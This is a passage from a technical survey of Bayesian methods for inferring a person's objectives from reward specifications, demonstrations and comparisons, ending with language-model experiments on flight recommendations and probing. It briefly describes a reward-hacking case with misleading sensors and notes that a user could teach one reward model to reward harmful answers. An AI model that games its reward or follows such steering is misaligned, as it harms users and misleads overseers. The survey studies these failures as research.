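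The proportionality sign leaves out a normalizing term that is hard to compute, because it sums over every reward the designer could have written and requires solving a planning problem for each. One of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under $\tilde w$, then updates its belief as if a person had demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times.

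Maximising the average reward would waste most of this information. Suppose the robot considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 on lava equally likely, and a shortcut across one lava cell saves 4 points' worth of travel. The average weight is zero, so the robot would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several weight vectors from the posterior and choose the path $\xi$ with the best total under the worst case for each state:

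$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i^\top \phi(s).$$

The worst case for the shortcut is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the robot goes around. Using a single worst case for the whole path was less reliable, because one sample then had to include the worst case for every type of terrain.

The zero point of the reward affects worst-case planning, though it makes no difference when maximising an average. If an option's features are all zero, its worst case is zero, and the robot will choose it unless another option is better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to pick a reference point, and the average features from training worked best in their tests.

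In simulated grids, the method avoided lava that the designer had forgotten, even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It also handled a form of reward hacking in which two sensors always agreed during training, but one later mistook lava for the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. The method did worse when the designer wrote the reward for the output of a classifier that labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The labels are a nonlinear function of the raw measurements, so the robot had to find a weighted sum of measurements that matched the resulting behaviour and also estimate how uncertain that sum was. The designers were simulated, so these tests do not show whether the formula describes the mistakes real engineers make.

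The method still needs a prior that includes a good approximation to the true reward. If the robot's features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, a weighted sum of them would be unlikely to express what Alice wants. Caution can also make the robot miss rewards. It treats everything unfamiliar as potentially terrible, so it would avoid a cell full of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

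## Priors that make a few examples enough

Adding hypotheses to the prior lowers the risk of leaving out the true objective, but the agent then needs more evidence to tell them apart. An assistant may see only a handful of choices from a new user. These can be enough to infer the user's objective if the assistant has learned from earlier users which objectives are common and which tastes tend to occur in the same person.

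Suppose a restaurant serves ten spicy dishes, and a user may like or dislike each. There are 1,024 possible kinds of user, and if all were equally likely, the assistant would need at least ten yes-or-no answers to identify which kind a user is. But if nearly every earlier user liked either all ten dishes or none, one reliable answer is almost enough.

A hierarchical model expresses this with two levels. Parameters $\eta$ describe the population, and each person's $\theta$ is a draw from $p(\theta \mid \eta)$. With evidence $D$ from the new person and $D_{\text{past}}$ from earlier ones, the posterior is

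$$p(\theta \mid D, D_{\text{past}}) \propto p(D \mid \theta) \int p(\theta \mid \eta)\, p(\eta \mid D_{\text{past}})\, d\eta.$$

The integral is the prior for the new person. VariBAD learns such a prior from tasks that come with rewards, while the methods below use demonstrations or comparisons.

The earlier users have to differ in ways that affect what the assistant should recommend. If they all felt the same about noodles, the assistant can't learn from their choices that some people avoid noodles. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies this problem for models in which a few shared features determine everyone's reward. In these models, the training population must vary enough to reveal every feature that could change which response is best for someone, but it doesn't need to vary in ways that never change a recommendation.

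### The likelihood of a comparison

Most of this work uses comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write one. The standard likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If a user with objective $\theta$ compares responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the probability of choosing $y_1$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \theta) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x, y_1)}}{e^{r_\theta(x, y_1)} + e^{r_\theta(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_1) - r_\theta(x, y_2)\big),$$

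where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the scale of the reward. With $\beta = 2$, a user who likes spice values the spicy dish 0.7 above the plain one on this scale, and $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.67$, as before.

The formula describes one person who sometimes makes mistakes, but it fits a group of people with different preferences equally well. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* that the same probabilities arise if everyone is consistent but adds a personal offset to each option, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Fitting a reward model to pooled answers therefore can't separate noise from disagreement. If 60% of the answers favour the spicy dish, the model learns a reward difference of about 0.41 in either case.

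Repeated answers from the same person distinguish random choice from stable differences between people. If everyone chose spice at random 60% of the time, two answers from one person would agree 52% of the time. If six in ten people always chose spice and the rest never did, the two answers would always agree. To learn how people differ, a method therefore usually needs data showing which answers came from the same person.

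Few methods compute the hierarchical posterior exactly. They use one of four substitutes:

| Mechanism | What training stores | What changes for a new person | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned starting point | Initial weights of a reward model | The weights, by a few gradient steps | It returns one estimate with no measure of uncertainty |
| Weighted hypotheses | A fixed set of reward models | The weight on each one | None of them may fit |
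| Conditioning on examples | A network that reads examples | Only the network's input | The learned update may be wrong for unusual people |
| User variable | An encoder, and a reward model that takes its output | A short vector describing the person | The reward model may ignore the vector |

### A learned starting point

In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xu, Ratner and colleagues wanted an agent to infer a reward function over raw images from a few demonstrations. In 2012, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, and separately Choi and Kim, had extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to several tasks with a shared prior. Xu and colleagues instead used MAML's approach of learning a starting point and applied it to learning from demonstrations.

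Their method, MandRIL, splits the demonstrations for each training task $T$ into two sets. It starts from shared weights $w_0$ and takes a gradient step on the first set,

$$w_T = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_T^{\text{first}}(w_0),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the loss $L$ is low when the reward function makes the demonstrations probable. It then measures how well the adapted reward predicts the second set, and changes $w_0$ to improve this prediction across all tasks. MandRIL therefore doesn't look for a reward that suits the average task. It looks for one that a few demonstrations can turn into the right reward.

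The difference showed up in a simulated house, where an agent had to find an object or carry one to another room after receiving five demonstrations of each new task. With MandRIL's reward, the best policy succeeded in 90.7% of the finding tasks and 52.3% of the carrying tasks. With a reward learned from scratch, the success rates were 87.9% and 42.4%. Ordinary pretraining on all the earlier tasks, followed by the same kind of adaptation, did worse than starting from scratch, at 83.7% and 37.3%. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up with MandRIL at about 20 demonstrations, so the learned starting point mattered mainly when data were scarce.

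Why should a starting point act like a prior? Consider a single parameter and a quadratic loss with its minimum at $\hat w$ and curvature $h$, which measures the strength of the evidence. After $k$ gradient steps, the parameter is

$$w_k = \rho\, w_0 + (1 - \rho)\, \hat w, \qquad \rho = (1 - \alpha h)^k.$$

Stopping early keeps the estimate near the starting point, as a prior would. A Gaussian prior with mean $w_0$ and precision $c$ gives a posterior that peaks at the same kind of weighted average, with weight $c/(c + h)$ on $w_0$. The two averages are equal when $c = h\rho/(1-\rho)$. With $h = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, one step corresponds to a prior as strong as the evidence, two steps to a prior a third as strong, and three steps to one a seventh as strong.

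Unlike a real prior, however, this one changes as evidence arrives. For a single step, the formula reduces to $c = 1/\alpha - h$, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, the implied precision falls from 9 to 5 as $h$ rises from 1 to 5. Xu and colleagues note that the correspondence is exact only for a quadratic loss. For a deep network it is a coarse approximation, and the adapted weights are unlikely to be the peak of any posterior. Xu and colleagues also trained MandRIL with one gradient step but found that up to 20 steps helped on new tasks. Under this interpretation, the extra steps make the prior much weaker at test time than in training.

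A useful prior can come from restricting the form of the reward, as well as from related tasks. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for a robot arm from five demonstrations by considering only short programs that score the movements of tracked objects. A language model proposes the structure of the program, and an optimiser sets its numbers. The reward still worked when the researchers changed the object, its position or the camera angle. However, it supplements a separate success signal, so the demonstrations teach the robot to recognise progress towards a known goal and don't have to identify the goal.

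Meta Reward Modeling applies the idea of a learned starting point to comparisons. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write user $u$'s reward as a weighted sum of shared base functions,

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x, y).$$

Training fits the base functions $\phi_k$ and the starting weights. For a new user, one gradient step on the Bradley–Terry loss adapts the weights and keeps the base functions fixed. The main experiments used only two base functions. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes which response scores higher, so a single number, the angle of the weight vector, determines how responses are ranked for a user.

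On the PRISM conversations, the best version of Meta Reward Modeling correctly predicted 65.2% of new users' choices, compared with 64.5% for the best competing personalised method and 64.2% for a single Bradley–Terry model shared by all users. This small lead is partly due to features from a newer pretrained model. With the older features that most competitors used, Meta Reward Modeling scored 64.9%. On a dataset of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 100 training comparisons per user, it scored 69.6% with the newer features and 69.0% with the older ones, against 68.6% for the best competitor.

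The ablation is better evidence for the prior. When Cai and colleagues fitted each user's weights independently, without a learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below that of the shared model. So with this little data, personalising without a prior was worse than not personalising. They also gave more weight in training to users whose choices the adapted model still predicted badly, but this raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Some of those users may be in that tenth by chance, because each made few test choices.

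### A weighted set of hypotheses

HyRe (Lee, Williams and colleagues) trains 100 reward models in advance and uses a new person's choices to decide which to trust. Each model is a small output head on a shared network, and together the heads add 0.03% to the network's two billion parameters. All the heads train on the same pooled comparisons, with no record of who made them. Each head contains a fixed random component, so the heads tend to disagree where the training data don't determine the answer.

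For a new user, HyRe starts with equal weights and counts the errors $L_k$ that head $k$ makes on the user's choices. The new weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}.$$

If three heads make 0, 1 and 3 errors, the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 after rounding. A response's personalised score is the weighted average of the heads' scores.

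Lee, Williams and colleagues describe this as generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with another loss. With error counts, the update is also ordinary Bayesian inference under a crude likelihood, in which the correct head agrees with each of the user's choices with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. Each error therefore multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37, however confident the head was. With a true log-likelihood, a head that gave a choice a probability of 0.001 would lose almost all its weight, even if the user had clicked it by mistake. On one set of questions that a model should decline to answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts but only to 62.3% with log-likelihoods.

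The gains were smaller on RewardBench, a broad test of reward models in which types of task take the place of users. A two-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.4% before the heads were added. An equal average of the heads scored 87.1%, weights based on one example 86.5%, and weights based on five 88.5%. One example therefore gave a lower score than equal averaging, and five only restored the original performance. An eight-billion-parameter model went from 94.0% to 94.3% with one example and 94.7% with five. The best possible weights, chosen using the test answers, would have given 93.1% for the smaller model and 97.2% for the larger, so much better combinations of the heads existed than those found with five examples.

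No choice of weights helps if none of the heads fits. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested HyRe on comparisons where the better response was the more harmless one. Averaging the heads equally was right 50.9% of the time, reweighting them was right 57.7% of the time, and retraining the model on such comparisons reached 73.3%. Reweighting gave no improvement on four image and text datasets where the inputs had changed rather than anyone's preferences.

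The weights don't reveal such a failure. If every head gets five of a user's ten choices wrong, each keeps its initial weight. If one head gets four wrong and the rest get five wrong, that head gains weight although it is barely better than a coin flip. To detect the failure, a designer would have to look at the raw error counts, which the normalisation removes.

### Conditioning on examples

A network can also adapt to a person without changing its weights, by taking their earlier choices as input. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) put a few of a user's labelled comparisons into a language model's prompt, followed by a new question. They train the model on many users to favour the response that each user prefers. If each comparison gives a yes-or-no answer, $N$ of them can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user, or 256 with eight examples.

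FSPO has no separate reward model. It treats

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the reward, where $\pi$ is the model with the user's examples in its prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a training constant rather than the user's reliability. Giving a response a higher reward is then the same as making the model more likely to write it, so FSPO adapts a policy directly.

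Their best training objective, IPO, pushes the difference between the chosen response's log-ratio and the other's towards a fixed value $t$. If the examples leave a probability $p$ that the user prefers the first response, the average squared error is smallest when the first response's log-ratio exceeds the second's by $(2p - 1)t$. A perfectly trained model would therefore make the first response more likely by an amount that reflects the Bayesian prediction, without representing a posterior over users.

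Singh and colleagues could not collect enough data from real people, so they generated over a million comparisons from synthetic users. Their early user descriptions were so vague that a user with no stated diet might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in the next. A language model added details to each description until the choices were consistent, which reduced the average entropy of a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a coin flip has 0.69). They also discarded data in which users disagreed too much, because the model can transfer what it learns from one user to another only if their tastes overlap.

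A judge compared each method's answers with those of the original model. On questions from new synthetic users, the judge preferred FSPO's answers 82.6% of the time. This rose to 90.3% when the FSPO model wrote a description of the user before answering, almost as high as the 90.9% that the original model reached with the true description in its prompt. Putting the examples into the original model's prompt gave 63.2%. But ordinary IPO training gave 72.4%, so more than half of FSPO's improvement over the original model may have little to do with personalisation.

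In a study with 50 real people, FSPO's answers won 68% of comparisons against the original model and 72% against a model trained on varied responses, so training on synthetic data transferred to real users to some extent. Singh and colleagues did not include the IPO model in this study, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the user and how much from better answers in general.

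Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, also put example comparisons into the input, but they adapt a reward model and give it an explicit measure of uncertainty. For each response, their network outputs a utility $u$ and a confidence score. The unknown is $z$, the probability that this user prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the approximate posterior is a Beta distribution,

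$$q(z) = \text{Beta}\big(\mu\tau,\ (1-\mu)\tau\big), \qquad \mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2).$$

The mean $\mu$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and $\tau$, which is higher when the confidence scores are higher, makes the distribution narrower. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_q[\log z] + \frac{\lambda}{N}\, \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{Beta}(\alpha_0, \beta_0)\big),$$

where $y_1$ is the response the user chose and $N$ is the number of examples in the input. The first term favours a mean near 1, and the second pulls the distribution towards the prior, less strongly as $N$ grows.

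They prove that for a single labelled comparison, this loss has a unique minimum at

$$\tau^* = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 + \frac{N}{\lambda}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{\alpha_0 + N/\lambda}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + N/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a uniform prior ($\alpha_0 = \beta_0 = 1$), the optimal mean is 2/3 for one example and $17/18 \approx 0.94$ for sixteen. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same values for a coin that has landed heads every time. The theorem ensures that the model never becomes completely certain, because complete certainty would encourage a policy to exploit the model's errors. The main experiments, however, used $\lambda = 0.1$, which raises the optimal mean to 0.92 for one example and 0.994 for sixteen.

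The formula depends on the number of examples but not on their content, so sixteen comparisons about poetry would justify the same confidence about a legal question as sixteen about law. If the trained network is less confident after irrelevant or contradictory examples, it has learned this from training on many labelled comparisons whose outcomes it could not predict.

On RM-Bench, a test of chat, safety, code and maths preferences, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley–Terry model scored 70.2% with no examples, so the method needed dozens of examples to match a good general-purpose reward model on preferences that model already captured. The method has a clearer advantage when the examples contradict the usual preferences. When Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the labels in two safety datasets, it followed the new preference on up to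 89% of comparisons, which a fixed model can't do. A user can therefore also teach it to reward harmful answers.

The second term, which pulls towards the prior, accounted for most of the improvement. A test with 32 examples compared the share of examples that had been reversed with the share of comparisons on which the model followed the reversed preference. The average gap was 0.26 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with examples in the input, 0.25 for the Beta version without the second term, and 0.10 for the full method. This does not test Bayesian calibration, though. If 30% of a user's labels are reversed at random, the majority preference is still the best guess on each new comparison, so an ideal learner would almost never follow the reversed preference, rather than following it 30% of the time.

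A simple enough network can fail to recover a user's preferences even with unlimited examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a one-layer transformer that averages the labelled feature differences in its input and applies a fixed linear map to the result. Suppose the two dishes in every comparison differ by one unit of spice, and $\theta$ is the value of that unit to the user. As the number of examples grows, the average approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$, but no fixed linear map can turn $\tanh(\theta/2)$ into $\theta$ for every user. A map that is correct for $\theta = 1$ returns 1.96 for a user with $\theta = 3$, so the model predicts that this user chooses the spicier dish 88% of the time, when the true rate is 95%. With several features, the errors can also change which option the model ranks first.

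Sun and colleagues show that adding response times fixes this, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. They also conclude that adapting to unseen users from binary choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but their theorem covers only the one-layer model. In the example, the nonlinear formula $\theta = 2\,\text{artanh}(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average, recovers the user's taste exactly from the choices, which a linear map can't do.

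### A variable for each user

VariBAD describes a task with a short vector that an encoder infers from rewards. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do the same for a user and comparisons. Their method, VPL, has an encoder that reads a few of the user's labelled comparisons $D$ and outputs a normal distribution $q(z \mid D)$ over the user's vector $z$. A reward model then takes $z$ as an extra input. The two train together by maximising

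$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid D)}\big[\log p(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $y$ is the user's choice between two new options $s_A$ and $s_B$, and $p(\cdot)$ in the first term is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL with simulated users who each cared about one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two kinds of user, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices, while a shared Bradley–Terry model predicted 49.8%, no better than guessing. With four kinds, VPL scored 61.5% and the shared model 53.5%. They had removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so the shared model had little chance of predicting well. When Cai and colleagues tested both models on real PRISM users, VPL scored 64.0% for new users and the shared model 64.2%.

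VPL can also guide a policy. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues trained one policy that takes $z$ as an input and adapts when the encoder updates $z$. Comparisons determine only differences within one user's rewards, and the learned rewards were much larger for some values of $z$ than for others, which made it hard to train a single policy for everyone. They therefore replaced each state's reward with the average probability that the user prefers that state to others, which always lies between 0 and 1.

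Replacing each state's reward with its average probability of winning a comparison improved the policies, but it can make them optimize something other than what the user wants. Suppose three states are worth 0, 1 and 10. Their average probabilities of winning a comparison with the other two are about 0.13, 0.37 and 1.00. Three visits to the second state then score higher than one visit to the third, although they are worth only 3 instead of 10. The substitution is safest when a task has a single goal to reach, as in most of the tests.

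Because the encoder outputs a distribution, VPL can choose the questions with the highest expected information gain about $z$. In the robot tasks, these questions matched the performance of random ones with half as many answers.

The main weakness of VPL is posterior collapse, in which the reward model ignores $z$. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two reasons. Human feedback is noisy and texts are hard to compress, so $z$ is unreliable early in training, when the reward model learns whether to use it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and both responses, which let it predict most choices without information about the user. The paper's remedy is to create an imaginary user who makes the opposite choices to a real user, and to train the encoder to give the two clearly different vectors.

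*VISTA* (2026) uses this remedy to infer people's values from a few survey answers, and checks for collapse by giving the model another person's vector. If predictions are just as good with the wrong vector, the model has learned nothing about individuals. *VISTA* also combines the user variable with a learned starting point by refining the encoder's estimate for each person and penalizing large moves from an initial estimate that draws on the whole population. The penalty matters most when the person has answered few questions.

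VPL has had trouble in robot simulations too. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), its encoder produced invalid numbers in two environments. The paper calls this posterior collapse, but it is a numerical failure, not a case of the reward model ignoring its input. VPL also predicted unseen users' choices less accurately than the paper's own methods, and policies trained on its rewards did worse.

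Lee, Kweon and colleagues argue that VPL does poorly with few comparisons because it infers each user in isolation. In their method, Variational Reward Factorization, each comparison $i$ produces a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Multiplying these distributions gives the user's own distribution, with

$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

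The method compares this distribution with a set of shared distributions, each representing a style such as formality, and gives more weight to the reward functions of the closest styles. It outperformed VPL and three other personalised reward models on three benchmarks, for both familiar and new users.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues wanted the estimate to be less certain for a user whose choices conflict, but the formula for $\sigma_u^2$ does not do this. Two comparisons with a variance of 1 each give a user variance of 0.5 whether their means are 1 and 1 or 1 and −1. The conflict moves the mean to 0, where several styles may be about equally close, and the method then spreads its weight over them. PEARL multiplies normal distributions in the same way, and You and Kurniawati's objection about each factor's share of the prior seems to apply here too.

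### Which methods are Bayesian

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to full Bayesian inference. It starts with a library of models, each an expert in one reward, and treats the user's weights on these rewards as the unknown $\theta$. Each time the user chooses between two options, the method updates an explicit prior using the differences in the options' rewards. In simulations, its 90% intervals contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users followed the assumed model and prior, so these results confirm the calculation but not the assumptions. The method then merges the experts using only the posterior mean, so two users with the same mean get the same merged model, however uncertain the estimates of their weights are.

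HyRe applies its update exactly, but its hypotheses come from random components in the network, and their equal starting weights don't reflect how common each taste is. VPL and the method of Hong, Tang and Wang each use a network to approximate an explicit posterior. FSPO, MandRIL and Meta Reward Modeling have no explicit posterior and are Bayesian at most by analogy.

An approximate posterior can also be used in a way that discards its uncertainty. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of VPL that sets the variance of $z$ to zero during evaluation, for consistency. This treats the estimate of $z$ as exact, no matter how few comparisons it is based on. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that a user's reward difference between two responses is 4 and a 0.1 chance that it is −4. Averaging the choice probabilities gives 0.89,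 while using the average difference of 3.2 gives 0.96. Both methods rank the same response first, but an assistant that used 0.96 to decide whether to ask the user a question would be overconfident.

FSPO and the merged experts adapt the model that writes the responses, and in the robot tasks VPL adapts the policy by giving it $z$ as an input. The other methods that learn from comparisons adapt only a reward model, so they need another step to turn its scores into behaviour. The simplest is to generate several responses and pick the one with the highest score. When Lee, Williams and colleagues did this with summaries, HyRe's choice beat a random one 62.4% of the time after four examples, compared with 61.4% for an equal average of the heads. Hong, Tang and Wang used their reward model to train a policy for maths problems, with eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions as examples. The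 policy solved 53.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 50.4% for one trained with a program that checked the final answers.

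## Language models that update on a user's choices

The methods for learning from a few comparisons mostly adapted a separate reward model. Many assistants have no such model, so the language model has to infer the user's objective from their earlier choices in the prompt while it computes its next reply.

One theoretical reason to expect this to work is that training a model to predict well over many tasks also trains it to approximate Bayesian updating, as with the dinner assistant's network. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026) applies this argument to language models by treating training text as a mixture over hidden "concepts", which could include a person's tastes. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) explains learning from examples in a prompt in the same way. But real language models only partly behave like this. For instance, their predictions can depend on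 the order of the examples, which should make no difference.

### The flight task

We can test a model's inference directly only on a problem small enough for us to compute the exact posterior. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses such a problem, in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user for five rounds. Each round offers three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then learns which one the user chose.

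Each feature is scaled between 0 and 1, and the hidden objective $\theta$ gives each a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to every feature. The user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum.

The ideal Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. Suppose the three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest. This eliminates the 250 users with a positive weight on price and leaves 374, whose average weight on price is −0.50. The assistant then recommends the flight that scores highest under the average weights.

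After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian assistant matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. The Bayesian assistant's accuracy is not quite the upper bound they treat it as, because the flight with the highest expected reward is not always the one the user is most likely to choose. If there is a 0.4 chance that a user's weight on price is −1 and a 0.6 chance that it is 0.5, the average is −0.1, so the assistant recommends the cheapest flight, although the user will probably choose the most expensive.

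The language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Qiu, Sha and colleagues had already found this lack of improvement in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, and the best model, Llama 3 70B, from 45% to 58%. People playing the assistant reached 47%. Gemma did no better with thirty rounds instead of five, or when asked to reason step by step. These models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues left open how models trained to reason at length would do.

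Part of Gemma's difficulty was in using a belief about the user's preferences. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's posterior in words, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. They also asked Gemma, with the posterior in its prompt, to rate the user's preference for each feature. Passing these ratings to the exact decision rule produced the right recommendation 62% of the time.

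### Why an informed guess can teach more than the right answer

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on 6,240 simulated conversations, ten for each user. In one version, oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight the user will choose. In the other, Bayesian teaching, it recommends what the ideal Bayesian assistant would, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives Gemma's accuracy after five rounds. Neither version included training on hotels or shopping.

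| Training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| The user's true choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| The Bayesian assistant's recommendations | 76% | 66% | 73% |

Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did better with Bayesian teaching than with oracle teaching on all three tasks, even though the Bayesian assistant is sometimes wrong. One possible reason is that oracle teaching gives noisier targets. Two users can make identical choices for two rounds and then differ in the third. Oracle teaching then gives two different targets for the same history, and the model has to see many such cases to learn which choice is more likely. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on the history, so the target is the same for both users. With unlimited data, a model trained on true choices should also learn the correct probabilities,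 since these give the best predictions. However, the researchers saw no significant improvement from more examples, so noisy targets may not be the whole explanation.

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026), van Steenkiste and Linzen describe the method as teaching the model to maintain uncertainty by copying best guesses. A control experiment rules out the simpler explanation that any errors in the training data help, for example by preventing overfitting. When the oracle recommended a random wrong flight 40% of the time, about as often as the Bayesian assistant is wrong, Gemma reached only 45%.

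Gemma with Bayesian teaching was more accurate than the Bayesian assistant it learned from when simulated users chose a flight they did not prefer in 10% to 60% of cases. The same happened with choices from 500 real people, who were not always consistent with their stated preferences. Qiu and colleagues present this as an advantage of language models, but the assistant's likelihood gives zero probability to any mistake, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true $\theta$. An assistant with a Boltzmann likelihood would have been a fairer comparison.

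The untrained models also did well with real people from the start, but did not improve over the rounds. Most people like cheap flights, so a good prior can look like learning if a test includes too few unusual users.

### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model could match the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its belief about the user's preferences. Asking the model what the user prefers is an unreliable way to check. After Bayesian teaching, Qwen recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but choosing flights using its stated ratings of the user's preferences gave the right one only 36% of the time.

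Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, therefore examined the internal activations of the three Gemma models: the original, one trained on true choices (oracle-trained) and one trained on Bayesian recommendations (Bayes-trained). They tested whether each model behaves like the Bayesian assistant, represents its beliefs, acts on them, and turns them into choices by the same rule.

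The Bayes-trained model agreed with the assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases and the oracle-trained model in 69%. Reordering the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, although language models are often sensitive to order. The Bayes-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's, at 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the oracle-trained model.

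Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear maps, called probes, to predict the assistant's belief about each feature from the model's activations. The beliefs became decodable in the middle layers of both trained models, from about layers 15 to 25 of 42. After four rounds, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decoded belief and the assistant's was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess, depending on the feature. The probes recovered almost nothing from the original model, so they were not just computing the beliefs themselves.

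A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. The next experiment therefore changed the belief and observed the recommendation:

1. Take 500 conversations in which the assistant is most confident of some preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and average the model's activations.
2. In a new conversation, mix this average half and half with the model's own activations, across eight layers and 33 consecutive tokens.
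3. Check whether the recommendation changes when the assistant's would change under the new belief, and stays the same otherwise.

The score gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model unaffected by the edit would get about 0.5. The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the content of the edit matters.

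This result has limits. Editing a single layer and position had no effect, so the belief seems to be spread across layers and positions. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation. Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens to suit the Bayes-trained model, so the oracle-trained model may have scored low because its belief is located elsewhere, rather than because it ignores that belief.

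Next they swapped beliefs between the models. The oracle-trained model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with edits taken from the Bayes-trained model, whose own score fell from 0.77 to 0.61 when the edits went the other way. Better beliefs helped the oracle-trained model, but not enough to match the Bayes-trained model's original score.

A separate test helps explain the difference between the two models. The test applied the Bayesian assistant's exact decision rule to each model's decoded beliefs and measured agreement with the assistant again. For the Bayes-trained model, agreement rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model already used its beliefs almost as well as the exact rule could. This is why the paper's title describes such models as being as Bayesian as their beliefs allow. For the oracle-trained model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The exact rule thus cuts the difference between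 the models from 0.15 to 0.08, so roughly half of it comes from how they use their beliefs and half from the beliefs themselves.

How the model computes the belief remains unclear. It could update a running posterior after each round, or gather the evidence from all rounds at the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested each method by blocking the information flow that the other needs. Agreement fell to 0.56 when the model could only make running updates and to 0.68 when it could only gather evidence at the end. The second method seems closer to what the model does, but neither accounts for its full performance.

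### Learning what to ask

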